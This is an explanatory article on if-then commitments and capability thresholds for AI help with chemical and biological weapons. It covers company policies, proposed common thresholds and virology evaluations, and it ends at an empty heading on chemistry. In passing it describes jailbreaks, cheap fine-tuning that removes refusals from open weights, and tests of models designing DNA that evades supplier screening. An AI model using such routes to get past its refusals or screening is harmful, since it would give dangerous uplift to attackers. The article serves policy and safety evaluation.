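# AI advice on chemical and biological weapons: the capability threshold and the safeguards it triggers

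## The commitment and the danger it addresses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about chemistry and biology, and most of those answers help students, doctors and researchers. But since about 2023 AI companies and governments have worried that a good enough model could guide someone with no training through making a chemical or biological weapon. Their main response is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are.

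In a September 2024 paper, Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, worked through one such promise in detail (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He calls the threshold a tripwire. At the time, he thought that even the best models probably fell short of it, so the promise concerned systems that nobody had yet built. Since May 2025, however, developers have treated their leading models as at or near the threshold.

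Karnofsky discloses that he is an interested party. He is married to the president of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and through her has financial exposure to Anthropic and to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He also once sat on OpenAI's board, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its own if-then policy, as Fortune (2025) reported. His Carnegie Endowment profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, adds that he co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness. These ties don't affect the logic of the commitment, which anyone can check, but they are a reason for care with his judgement calls, such as how dangerous a model must be before costly safeguards are due.

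### An expert adviser for anyone

Karnofsky thinks a person with the right training could plausibly make and release certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get. Such a person might also be able to coach a novice remotely through a steady exchange of messages, photographs and video. Few people have this expertise, and even fewer also want to use it to cause harm. He cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. He adds that others might put the number lower, and that more people could probably make a chemical weapon than a biological one.

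If a model could do the expert's job, any number of people could consult it at once. The shortage of advisers would disappear, and the main remaining limit would be the number of people who want to do harm and will persist.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. If one person in a million would seriously try to kill on a large scale with such a weapon, a group of 30,000 experts would include 0.03 such people, which most likely means nobody. A group of 100 million educated people with an expert adviser on call would include 100. The calculation is crude, because the wish to do harm and the ability to do it may not be independent, and many who have the wish would give up in the first week. But it isolates the model's effect, which is to enlarge the group, not to change anyone's motives.

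Each premise can be challenged, and Karnofsky raises most of the challenges himself. Experts disagree about how feasible biological weapons are for a lone skilled person, though he thinks a 2018 report by the US National Academies leans toward his view. As of 2024, nobody had publicly shown that remote coaching works, though he mentions experiments then under way whose details were not public. An obvious doubt is whether such coaching can convey tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The danger also depends on what else society does. If suppliers controlled key materials and technologies such as synthetic DNA well enough, even excellent advice might not be enough to produce a weapon.

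History partly supports the worry. Karnofsky cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that spent heavily on chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, and describes its more challenging projects as ultimately unsuccessful. That is fair if success means the mass slaughter the sect wanted, though its nerve agent did kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. So groups with the motive exist, and at least one of them had money and patience and still fell well short of its aims. The hypothesis depends on whether better advice would have let the sect achieve them.

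### The promise and its figures

The "if" in the Carnegie Endowment paper is a model whose interactive advice can give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Karnofsky's footnotes give illustrative figures. The actor would probably have a college education but no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. He sets no figure for "catastrophically damaging" but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point.

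The threshold is very sensitive to these figures. If the imagined actor had ten times the money, he would need less help from the model, so a weaker model would reach the threshold. A model that raised a novice's chances from almost nothing to 9 percent would stay below the 10 percent cut-off, yet if a hundred people tried, about nine would succeed. A sensible cut-off therefore depends on how many people are likely to try, which nobody knows well.

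The wording also has a gap, because it refers to the actor's total chance of success and not to uplift, the increase the model brings over a baseline such as internet search. Read literally, it would put a useless model over the threshold if a novice could already produce the weapon with a search engine. Karnofsky fixes this in his description of the ideal test, which requires people with the model to do better than a control group without it. His December version of the threshold also requires the model to advise as effectively as a human expert, which connects the wording to the hypothesis behind it.

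The "then" has two halves:

- **Deployment.** The developer may offer the model only in ways and settings where a determined actor would reliably fail to get the advice. A determined actor is someone who keeps trying, with time, skill and repeated attempts.
- **Storage.** The developer may keep the model only where a terrorist, alone or in an organisation, would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

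A developer that cannot manage both should neither deploy nor store a model with the capability until it can.

The ban on storage is the more drastic part of that rule. Training a model produces its weights, so a developer that has finished training is already storing them. The developer can therefore comply only by stopping short of the threshold, which Karnofsky says likely means pausing development once warning signs appear. Anthropic included a margin in its first policy, from 2023, so that it could stop in time. It designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of concern and planned to repeat them each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, with the margin sized to cover sixfold growth.

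Karnofsky provisionally assumes a version of the commitment whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but he does not claim to have shown that they do. He says the balance depends on which weapons count and how much risk they really pose. He does argue that the commitment suits people who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them soon would get early safeguards, while those who expect them late or never would give up little beyond the cost of running tests. That seems right as long as the tests work. If they trigger safeguards too early, the sceptics have to accept restrictions against a danger that isn't there. If they trigger too late, the safeguards arrive after the danger they were meant to prevent.

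### Why both halves are necessary

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model produces good text. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model and alter it without asking the developer. Users of a commercial chatbot don't have access to the file. They send text to the company's computers and get text back. Some developers do publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

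Before release, developers usually train the model further so that it declines dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This refusal training does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier, and two kinds of attack exploit that.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Jailbreaks were easy to find in 2024, as testers at the UK government's AI Safety Institute had recently shown. Karnofsky called reliable refusal an unsolved problem, at least for a model that still had to answer harmless questions. A developer might instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. But finding all the relevant text is hard, and removing it could make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Correcting an omission afterwards would require another very expensive training run.

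The other attack requires the model's weights. Someone who has them can undo the refusals by training the model a little more to comply. Karnofsky cites experiments in which Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this cheaply to Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. The developer also cannot monitor requests to a private copy or cut off the person running it by closing an account.

Each half of the commitment therefore fails without the other. A terrorist group that has copied the file can train away even the strongest refusals. Guarding the file doesn't help if the public chatbot gives the same advice to anyone who phrases the question cleverly. An open release removes the storage protection. Karnofsky sees a case for barring open release above the threshold but leaves the matter undecided, because open models bring large benefits and some risks may justify guarding a commercial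 model without justifying the loss of an open one.

### What makes a good threshold

By late 2024 several companies had published thresholds, with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published that December, proposed five criteria:

- The capability connects to a plausible threat, one that adds to the risks society already faces.
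- Cutting the risk to a low level could take difficult safeguards. If a quick and cheap fix exists, developers should simply apply it, and no conditional promise is necessary.
- Without those safeguards the potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, or both.
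- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion excludes the most candidates. The lower figure is roughly the estimated cost of NotPetya, the 2017 cyberattack that Karnofsky uses as an example elsewhere in the paper. The damage also has to stay high after society has reacted. AI-assisted fraud might not meet this requirement, since early cases would push banks to spend more on detection before losses grew too large. The dollar figures reflect a cost-benefit rule that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the value of useful applications they delay or restrict.

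He thinks advice to novices on weapons meets his damage threshold because Covid-19 caused trillions of dollars in losses. The comparison is strong for a pathogen that spreads between people but much weaker for chemical weapons, which do not spread this way, and he gives no separate estimate for them. He acknowledges that the damage estimates were informal and that no in-depth public analysis yet supported any of his thresholds. The $100 billion and $10 billion figures are best read as showing how severe the potential damage must be before he would ask for costly safeguards, not as forecasts.

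A separate threshold covers models that could bring several moderately resourced government weapons programmes up to the level of a well-funded team of the world's best experts as of 2023. The novice threshold concerns the spread of weapons that experts can already make, but a state programme might use AI to design new and worse ones, in secret and without the risk of recruiting top scientists. Karnofsky argues that this could raise the danger of war or of an accidental release, and that an engineered weapon could do more damage than a natural pandemic.

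The safeguards would have to be stronger, since a government can put far more effort into jailbreaking a model or stealing its weights than a terrorist cell can. The tests would also change, with people who have some expertise attempting work that normally requires top experts. As a precedent, he mentions the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

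### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

The idea is about a year older than these papers. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Anthropic credited it to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and already described its own policy as having an "if-then" structure. METR, a testing organisation that grew out of that centre, developed the approach with Karnofsky's help and published its own account in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections and the conditions under which going on without better ones would be too dangerous.

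Anthropic (2023) had announced its Responsible Scaling Policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and named terrorists or states using models to create bioweapons as one possible catastrophe. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the most notable part was the commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. (Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.) OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, which graded risks from low to critical and allowed deployment only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower. Google DeepMind's framework, published by mid-2024, included a threshold for helping non-experts develop known biological threats but let the company choose the matching safeguards case by case.

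Governments then took up the same kind of commitment. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each promised to publish a framework stating when a severe risk would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below that point. The UK government also announced that 27 countries agreed at the close of the summit to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. More organisations had joined the companies' commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

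The Seoul promise was voluntary, and METR had warned eight months earlier that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. The promise also set no common threshold. Companies were to take advice from governments and other trusted parties, but each would decide for itself how much help with a weapon was too much.

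## How AI developers word the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined the threshold in a sentence or two of published policy. To do so, a company has to choose an imagined attacker, a kind of weapon, an amount of help from the model, and a baseline to compare that help with. Changing any of these choices can change whether the same model meets the threshold.

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI makes a similar division between High and Critical, while Google DeepMind has a single threshold, CBRN uplift level 1. The Anthropic rows in the table below follow Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. The other rows follow *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's framework of April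 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Threshold | Actor | Weapon | Amount of help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Known chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" them make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | None named |
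| OpenAI High | "Novice" actors | Known chemical or biological threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create the threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN weapons, in reference scenarios | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None named |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Novel weapons that could do as much damage as Covid-19 or more | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment | The best AI models of 2023 |
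| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or a model working alone | A highly dangerous novel threat, in the expert's case | Enable the expert to develop it, or complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | None named |

### The attacker and the weapon

In practice, the first three rows match less closely than they appear to, though Anterola and colleagues think the companies have converged on roughly the same idea.

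Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "low to medium resourced" actors and doesn't specify their expertise. Anterola and colleagues take this wording to imply about the same skill as a novice, but a trained virologist with little money would also fit it. A virologist would need less help than a novice, so a weaker model could reach the threshold.

As worded, OpenAI's High threshold is lower than Anthropic's in two ways. It sets no minimum on the damage, so read literally it covers a model that helps a novice make a known agent able to kill only a few people, whereas Anthropic's requires serious potential for catastrophe. OpenAI's also requires only that the novice could create the threat, while Anthropic's requires that the person could deploy it as well.

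The companies differ more over novel weapons. A model that let a leading expert develop a dangerous new agent could reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, but it would not necessarily reach CB-2, which concerns teams that lack such an expert. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of either threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI has not yet published a test for Critical with a pass mark. OpenAI still presented its tests of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as ruling Critical out.

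AI developers have largely stopped mentioning state weapons programmes in their thresholds. Karnofsky wanted a separate threshold for these programmes. Anthropic added one for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025, but its current policy refers to well-resourced teams instead. Anterola and colleagues place state programmes outside both CB-2 and Critical.

### How much help counts

Unlike Karnofsky's version, the companies' lower thresholds contain no figures. They depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", and two careful people could disagree about whether those words apply to the same test results.

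The problem extends well beyond these three companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used subjective terms with no measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

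Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young field. They also score what companies write down, which may differ from what the companies do. But they calculate that a company combining its peers' best practices would score 54 percent, so the limits of what is possible today don't fully explain the low scores.

The difference in wording reflects a disagreement about what a threshold should measure. OpenAI considers what the model enables a person to do, while Google DeepMind considers how much expected harm the model adds, which also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Anterola and colleagues point out, in their discussion of cyberattacks, that a model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. The same reasoning applies to biology, where Google DeepMind also refers to expected harm.

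As an invented example, suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. If five people try each year, the model adds an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year. If 500 people try, it adds ten. The expected harm is a hundred times greater in the second case, even though the model's ability is the same.

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what matters and avoids the weakness of a fixed cut-off such as Karnofsky's 10 percent, but anyone applying it has to estimate the number of would-be attackers. OpenAI's wording is easier to test because it doesn't require that estimate.

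### Compared with what?

OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The date is fixed, so the threshold does not rise as ordinary tools improve.

If the baseline moves with the technology, a developer can miss a large increase that happens in small steps. Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of success with the tools of 2021, and each of the next four generations of models adds two percentage points. The fourth model brings the chance to 10 percent, eight points higher than in 2021, but a developer that compares each model with the one before it could honestly report a small change at every release.

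A fixed baseline can lead a company to hold back a model even when doing so may protect very little, because other companies already offer the same help or someone has published it in an open-weight model. OpenAI allows for this elsewhere in its framework by considering "marginal risk", which takes other developers' behaviour into account. OpenAI can therefore find that a model adds a great deal compared with 2021 and still conclude that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards fall across the industry, since each company can use the others' behaviour to justify its own.

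The old baseline also gets harder to reproduce in an experiment. A fair control group would have to work without the AI-written answers that now appear in ordinary search results. Researchers can restrict the tools participants use during a test, but they can't remove what participants may already have learned from chatbots.

Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Any help GPT-4 could give counts as uplift under OpenAI's wording but is part of the baseline under Anthropic's. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that even the best models probably fell short of his threshold, which suggests that the 2023 models were of little use to weapon makers. If so, the difference between the two baselines is probably small. Anthropic gives no date in the wording of CB-1. Google DeepMind compares cyber help with a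 world without generative AI, but its threshold sentence for CBRN weapons mentions uplift without giving a baseline.

### The threshold that "many models" had already met

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. At the time, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold applied to any model that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and deploy weapons that could cause far more damage than Covid-19. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross this threshold.

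Anthropic also wrote in the card, in a passage Anterola and colleagues quote, that if one took the wording "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic called this a very literal reading that did not match the risks its policy addressed, and said it would probably revise the text. It also found CB-1 hard to apply with confidence.

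Anthropic introduced the new wording on 26 May in version 3.3 of its policy and kept it in version 3.4. A model now reaches CB-2 only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. On 28 May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 printed the old and new versions side by side. In it, Anthropic described the change as a clarification of what it had always meant and said its past arguments for why models fell short would work under either version. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic wrote more plainly that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to track the threat better.

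The revision probably made the threshold harder to reach overall, although two of its changes make it easier. The model's help previously had to be "significant", and now it must replace a world-leading specialist through the whole process. But the weapon's potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of Covid-19, rather than far greater. The imagined team is also richer, and a richer team generally needs less help from a model.

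A model that halves the time an expert team needs to develop a new weapon seems to provide significant help under the April wording, but under the May wording it doesn't count if the team already has the necessary specialists. Such a case is plausible. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic considers the uplift limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up those with existing expertise. Under the May wording, that uncertainty has little bearing on whether the model meets the threshold.

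### Correction or retreat?

The episode supports the common complaint that companies change their thresholds as their models approach them. Stelling and colleagues had already found in 2025 that some companies' commitments appeared to weaken between versions without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment when a company publishes no record of its changes and the reasons for them.

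Anthropic does publish such a record, which shows several earlier changes. In October 2024 the company stopped tying its thresholds to tests named in advance and dropped the sixfold safety margin in its first policy. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently did not warrant stricter safeguards at the level it first had in mind, so reaching that threshold would now prompt more testing instead. Anthropic revised its threshold for automating AI research in April 2026 and again that July.

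Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes are good. A test chosen a year in advance may miss a new danger or become too easy, and the company says the science of testing is not mature enough to show with confidence how large a margin should be. Still, the 2024 changes replaced conditions that outsiders could check with arguments they have to judge. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which tests will be decisive, and that developers may differ widely over what makes a good assessment.

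The reply to the complaint is that the early wording was a poor proxy for the risk. This seems right about the old CB-2, because a model that searches and summarises scientific papers well will significantly help almost any expert team, whatever the team is working on. If every useful model crosses the threshold, a developer cannot use it to tell when the danger has changed. Anthropic also announced that it planned to revise the text before it did so, which counts in its favour.

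But "clarification" describes Anthropic's practice better than it describes the change to the text. The company never applied the old sentence literally, so its own decisions may well have stayed the same. In April, someone relying on the published sentence could have argued that Anthropic's models had already met the condition. By June, the wording no longer supported that argument. An if-then commitment is supposed to let outsiders predict what a company will do, and they can't if the company follows an unwritten intention instead of the published condition.

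Anthropic rewrote CB-2 and left CB-1 alone, despite finding both hard to apply. The exact position of CB-1 now matters little, because the company already applies the corresponding safeguards by default to new models at the public frontier. The position of CB-2 matters more, because Anthropic plans to extend its protections to a wider set of uses once a model crosses it. For that level, Anthropic also recommends that the industry have safeguards able to withstand even well-resourced teams, though it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

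### A proposal for a common minimum

If each company writes and revises its own threshold, a company with a lenient one can move faster, which puts pressure on its competitors to follow. Anterola and colleagues want to limit this with a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

They illustrate the need with a case from cybersecurity. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk and introduced additional safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten. But Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no additional safeguards under that policy.

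For deliberate misuse, the proposal starts from expected harm per year:

**expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

The assessor makes this calculation once with the model and once without it, and the difference is the harm the model adds. Another multiplier reflects how the developer releases the model. It equals 1 for public access, is below 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can exceed 1 for open weights. A model might therefore be acceptable to release to a small group of vetted users but not as a public download.

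In cybersecurity, the method leads to a usable minimum. No model released before 2026 had completed the 32-step simulated attack, so Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate is reliably above zero with a fixed allowance of computing effort. They also estimate the damage in dollars, but they stress that the trigger depends on a change that a tester can observe, not on those estimates.

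Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put their base rate at effectively zero in the modern era. Analysts must therefore use judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They can correct estimates of cybercrime against breach reports, but there is no comparable record for biological weapons.

As an example with invented figures, suppose experts cannot say whether serious attempts will occur once a decade or ten times a year, or whether each has a 0.1 percent or a 10 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes then ranges from one every 10,000 years to one every year. A limit based on that range would mostly reflect the views of whoever chose the inputs.

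The existing tests cannot fill the gap either. Anterola and colleagues found none that models have not already mastered, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole route to an attack. Some question sets have become too easy, and others cover only part of the work. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the full process, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

One proposal for biology sets out a minimum threshold to use once better evidence exists. Specialists would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates and their uncertainty. The threshold would apply if the model raised the chance of success by more than an agreed factor, perhaps two, in at least one in ten simulated scenarios (the 90th percentile). The help would also have to come at the practical stages that currently stop people, because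 better background reading may change little if an attacker still fails in the laboratory.

The factor of two needs more justification than it gets. Raising a 10 percent chance to 19 percent adds far more danger than doubling a one-in-a-million chance, yet it falls short of a doubling. Expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues choose as their basic measure, depends on the absolute increase and on the number of people who try. Using a ratio avoids having to estimate the number of attempts, but it also loses the information that made expected harm an attractive measure.

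They leave the threshold for novel weapons for later because Google DeepMind has no equivalent and published tests provide little evidence about how much AI helps experts. For known weapons, a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on the missing methods. SaferAI, the nonprofit that scores company policies, is responsible for the risk models. The consortium's specialists may be able to narrow their disagreements and state their uncertainty more honestly, but they will still have no attacks to check their estimates against.

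## Testing what a model knows about weapons-relevant science

Nobody can test these thresholds directly, because that would mean asking people to make a weapon. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) still starts with that experiment, as a hypothetical, because it defines what every other test is meant to approximate. Determined novices would all have basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, and the experiment would compare how often they succeeded with and without the model.

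A laboratory study with a harmless substitute comes closest to testing real weapons work. Participants attempt tasks that resemble the hardest parts of that work, perhaps with a pathogen that does not spread between people. Researchers can also replace the model with a human specialist who coaches participants by text message. This version shows which steps novices find hardest and whether remote coaching works at all, though it provides no direct evidence about any particular model. Researchers can then use the transcripts to write questions for quicker tests.

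The most basic tests are quick ones in which the model answers questions about biology or chemistry, often in a form that a computer can mark. These were the most common tests in 2024, and they still produce many of the scores in system cards, because trials with human participants take far more time and money.

Karnofsky also describes a "limit eval", or limit evaluation, after which no practical way of testing the model's danger remains. For this threshold, it might have the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be of little use to a real attacker, but Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that it is dangerous and act on that assumption. The limit evaluation can also guide the design of quicker tests, which are useful if a model would have to pass them before it could pass the limit evaluation.

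### Why failing shows more than passing

A model is very unlikely to coach a novice through growing viruses if it cannot answer basic questions about the work. Even if it answers them correctly, it may lack other skills a coach needs, such as spotting a mistake the novice hasn't noticed.

Failing an easy test is stronger evidence about whether a model is dangerous than passing it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 98 percent of the time, and a harmless one would pass it 70 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to less than 2 percent, whereas a pass raises it only to about 26 percent.

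As models improve, even harmless ones start to pass the test nearly every time. The test is then saturated, meaning that it no longer separates one capable model from another. Every new model passes, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. Easy tests were reassuring while models did badly on them, but models no longer do badly on the main virology tests.

### Troubleshooting in the laboratory

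Much of the testing concerns practical laboratory problems. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, especially tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed.

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the test, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions, many based on problems from their own experiments.

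Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, so the low figure partly reflects the strict marking.

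Models quickly overtook the experts. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o outscored 53 percent of the experts and o3 outscored 95 percent. A year later, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent on the test, higher than every expert. Anthropic reports in its system card that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 59 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent, or 63.1 percent if refusals count as correct.

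These last figures do not show which model knows more virology, because Anthropic reports the highest score from several versions of Opus 5, including one without safeguards, while OpenAI gives two scores for a model trained to refuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard to make such differences visible. Developers would disclose what a test covers, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions.

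OpenAI uses the VCT and three other question sets to judge whether a model has reached High, the capability threshold for helping novices with known threats. The table gives Astra's results.

| Test | What the model gets | Human mark | Astra's score | If refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 questions, each with several statements to judge | 31% (about the 80th percentile of experts) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
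| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions on errors in published procedures | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 questions with four options each | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

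Astra falls short only on ProtocolQA, even though that test uses well-known procedures. Its scores on published and unpublished procedures are fairly close, but the scientists scored much higher on published procedures (54 percent) than on unpublished ones (36.4 percent). Some of that difference may come from who took part, since one group had only 19 people and the other only 12.

Developers also choose which human score to compare a model against. AI Frontiers objects that they set this score so high that real virologists with the skill to do serious harm could fall below it. On the VCT, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile and Anthropic uses the expert average, and both companies' models now reach both scores. But on ProtocolQA, a model could fall well short of the 80th percentile and still match a typical scientist. Karnofsky's worry is a model that advises as well as a human expert, so failing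 ProtocolQA is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Question format also affects scores. AI Frontiers reports that in 2025 o3 scored 78 percent on the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, against an expert average of 79 percent. Astra, a much newer model, scored far lower when it had to write its own answers. Recognising a solution is easier than producing one, and a novice with a failed experiment would not have a list of options to show the model.

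Tests of theory and literature saturated earlier. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with weapons, OpenAI's o1 had scored about 87 percent by April 2025, compared with 60 percent for experts. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with questions about bioweapons and with LAB-Bench, a broader set on biology research. SecureBio has since written 96 harder questions that models must answer in their own words, on knowledge that only a handful of world-class experts have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent and beat every human participant except one, who had answered only two questions.

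### Planning and design tasks

An attacker would need to combine many steps, and separate questions cannot test that ability. Anthropic therefore uses two long-form virology tasks in which a model with software tools designs a process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other.

These scores are harder to interpret than the VCT's because the 0.80 mark does not come from human performance. The tasks also leave little room for improvement. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the models compared there scored between 0.79 and 1.00.

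Another test measures whether a model can design DNA that would work as intended but evade the screening software DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Opus 5 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens against at least one screening method. This fell below Anthropic's "low concern" level, which requires success for all ten. That standard is generous, because an attacker needs only one pathogen. However, the test takes place entirely on a computer, and Anthropic is not confident that differences between models' scores would carry over to real orders.

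SecureBio tests models as agents that can run programs and use scientific software over many steps. GPT-5.5 outperformed the median expert on ABC-Bench, which covers designing DNA fragments, avoiding screening and programming a laboratory robot. A second set, ABLE, has nine tasks in which an agent redesigns a protein using specialised biology models. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, conclude that agents can use these tools effectively but apply their knowledge unevenly over long tasks.

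Tests of whether a model could help develop novel weapons use harmless design problems. In one, developed with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the model gets a set of RNA sequences and a measured score for each, but isn't told what the score means. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Opus 5 did better than the 75th percentile of that group at both prediction and design.

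In a second Dyno task, models predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapies will still assemble correctly. Using reasoning alone, Opus 5 outperformed a standard model trained on proteins. Anthropic calls such skills necessary but not sufficient for novel design, so a high score is an early warning. OpenAI has four tests for its Critical threshold, including its own version of the virus task, and Astra fell short on all four.

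### Specialists at the keyboard

Fixed questions miss dangers their writers did not think of. In red-teaming, specialists explore a model's abilities through open conversation and follow up on anything worrying. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours red-teaming two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5.

In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real but still unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a scientific paper and defended the mistake until the specialist pointed it out. A novice would probably have missed the error. The specialists thought the model would be less useful to novices because it tended to discuss concepts while withholding practical detail, but that it could still help experienced people choose a direction and find the main obstacles.

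Judgements like these draw on expertise, and no automatic test could have made the comparison with an unpublished study. However, such judgements are hard to repeat. There was no control group, and the model's refusals kept two of the specialists from finding out how much it knew about their fields. Anthropic did no expert red-teaming on Opus 5 because it had concluded that the model was no more capable overall in this area than Mythos 5, which it had already assessed.

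### Chemistry is mostly missing

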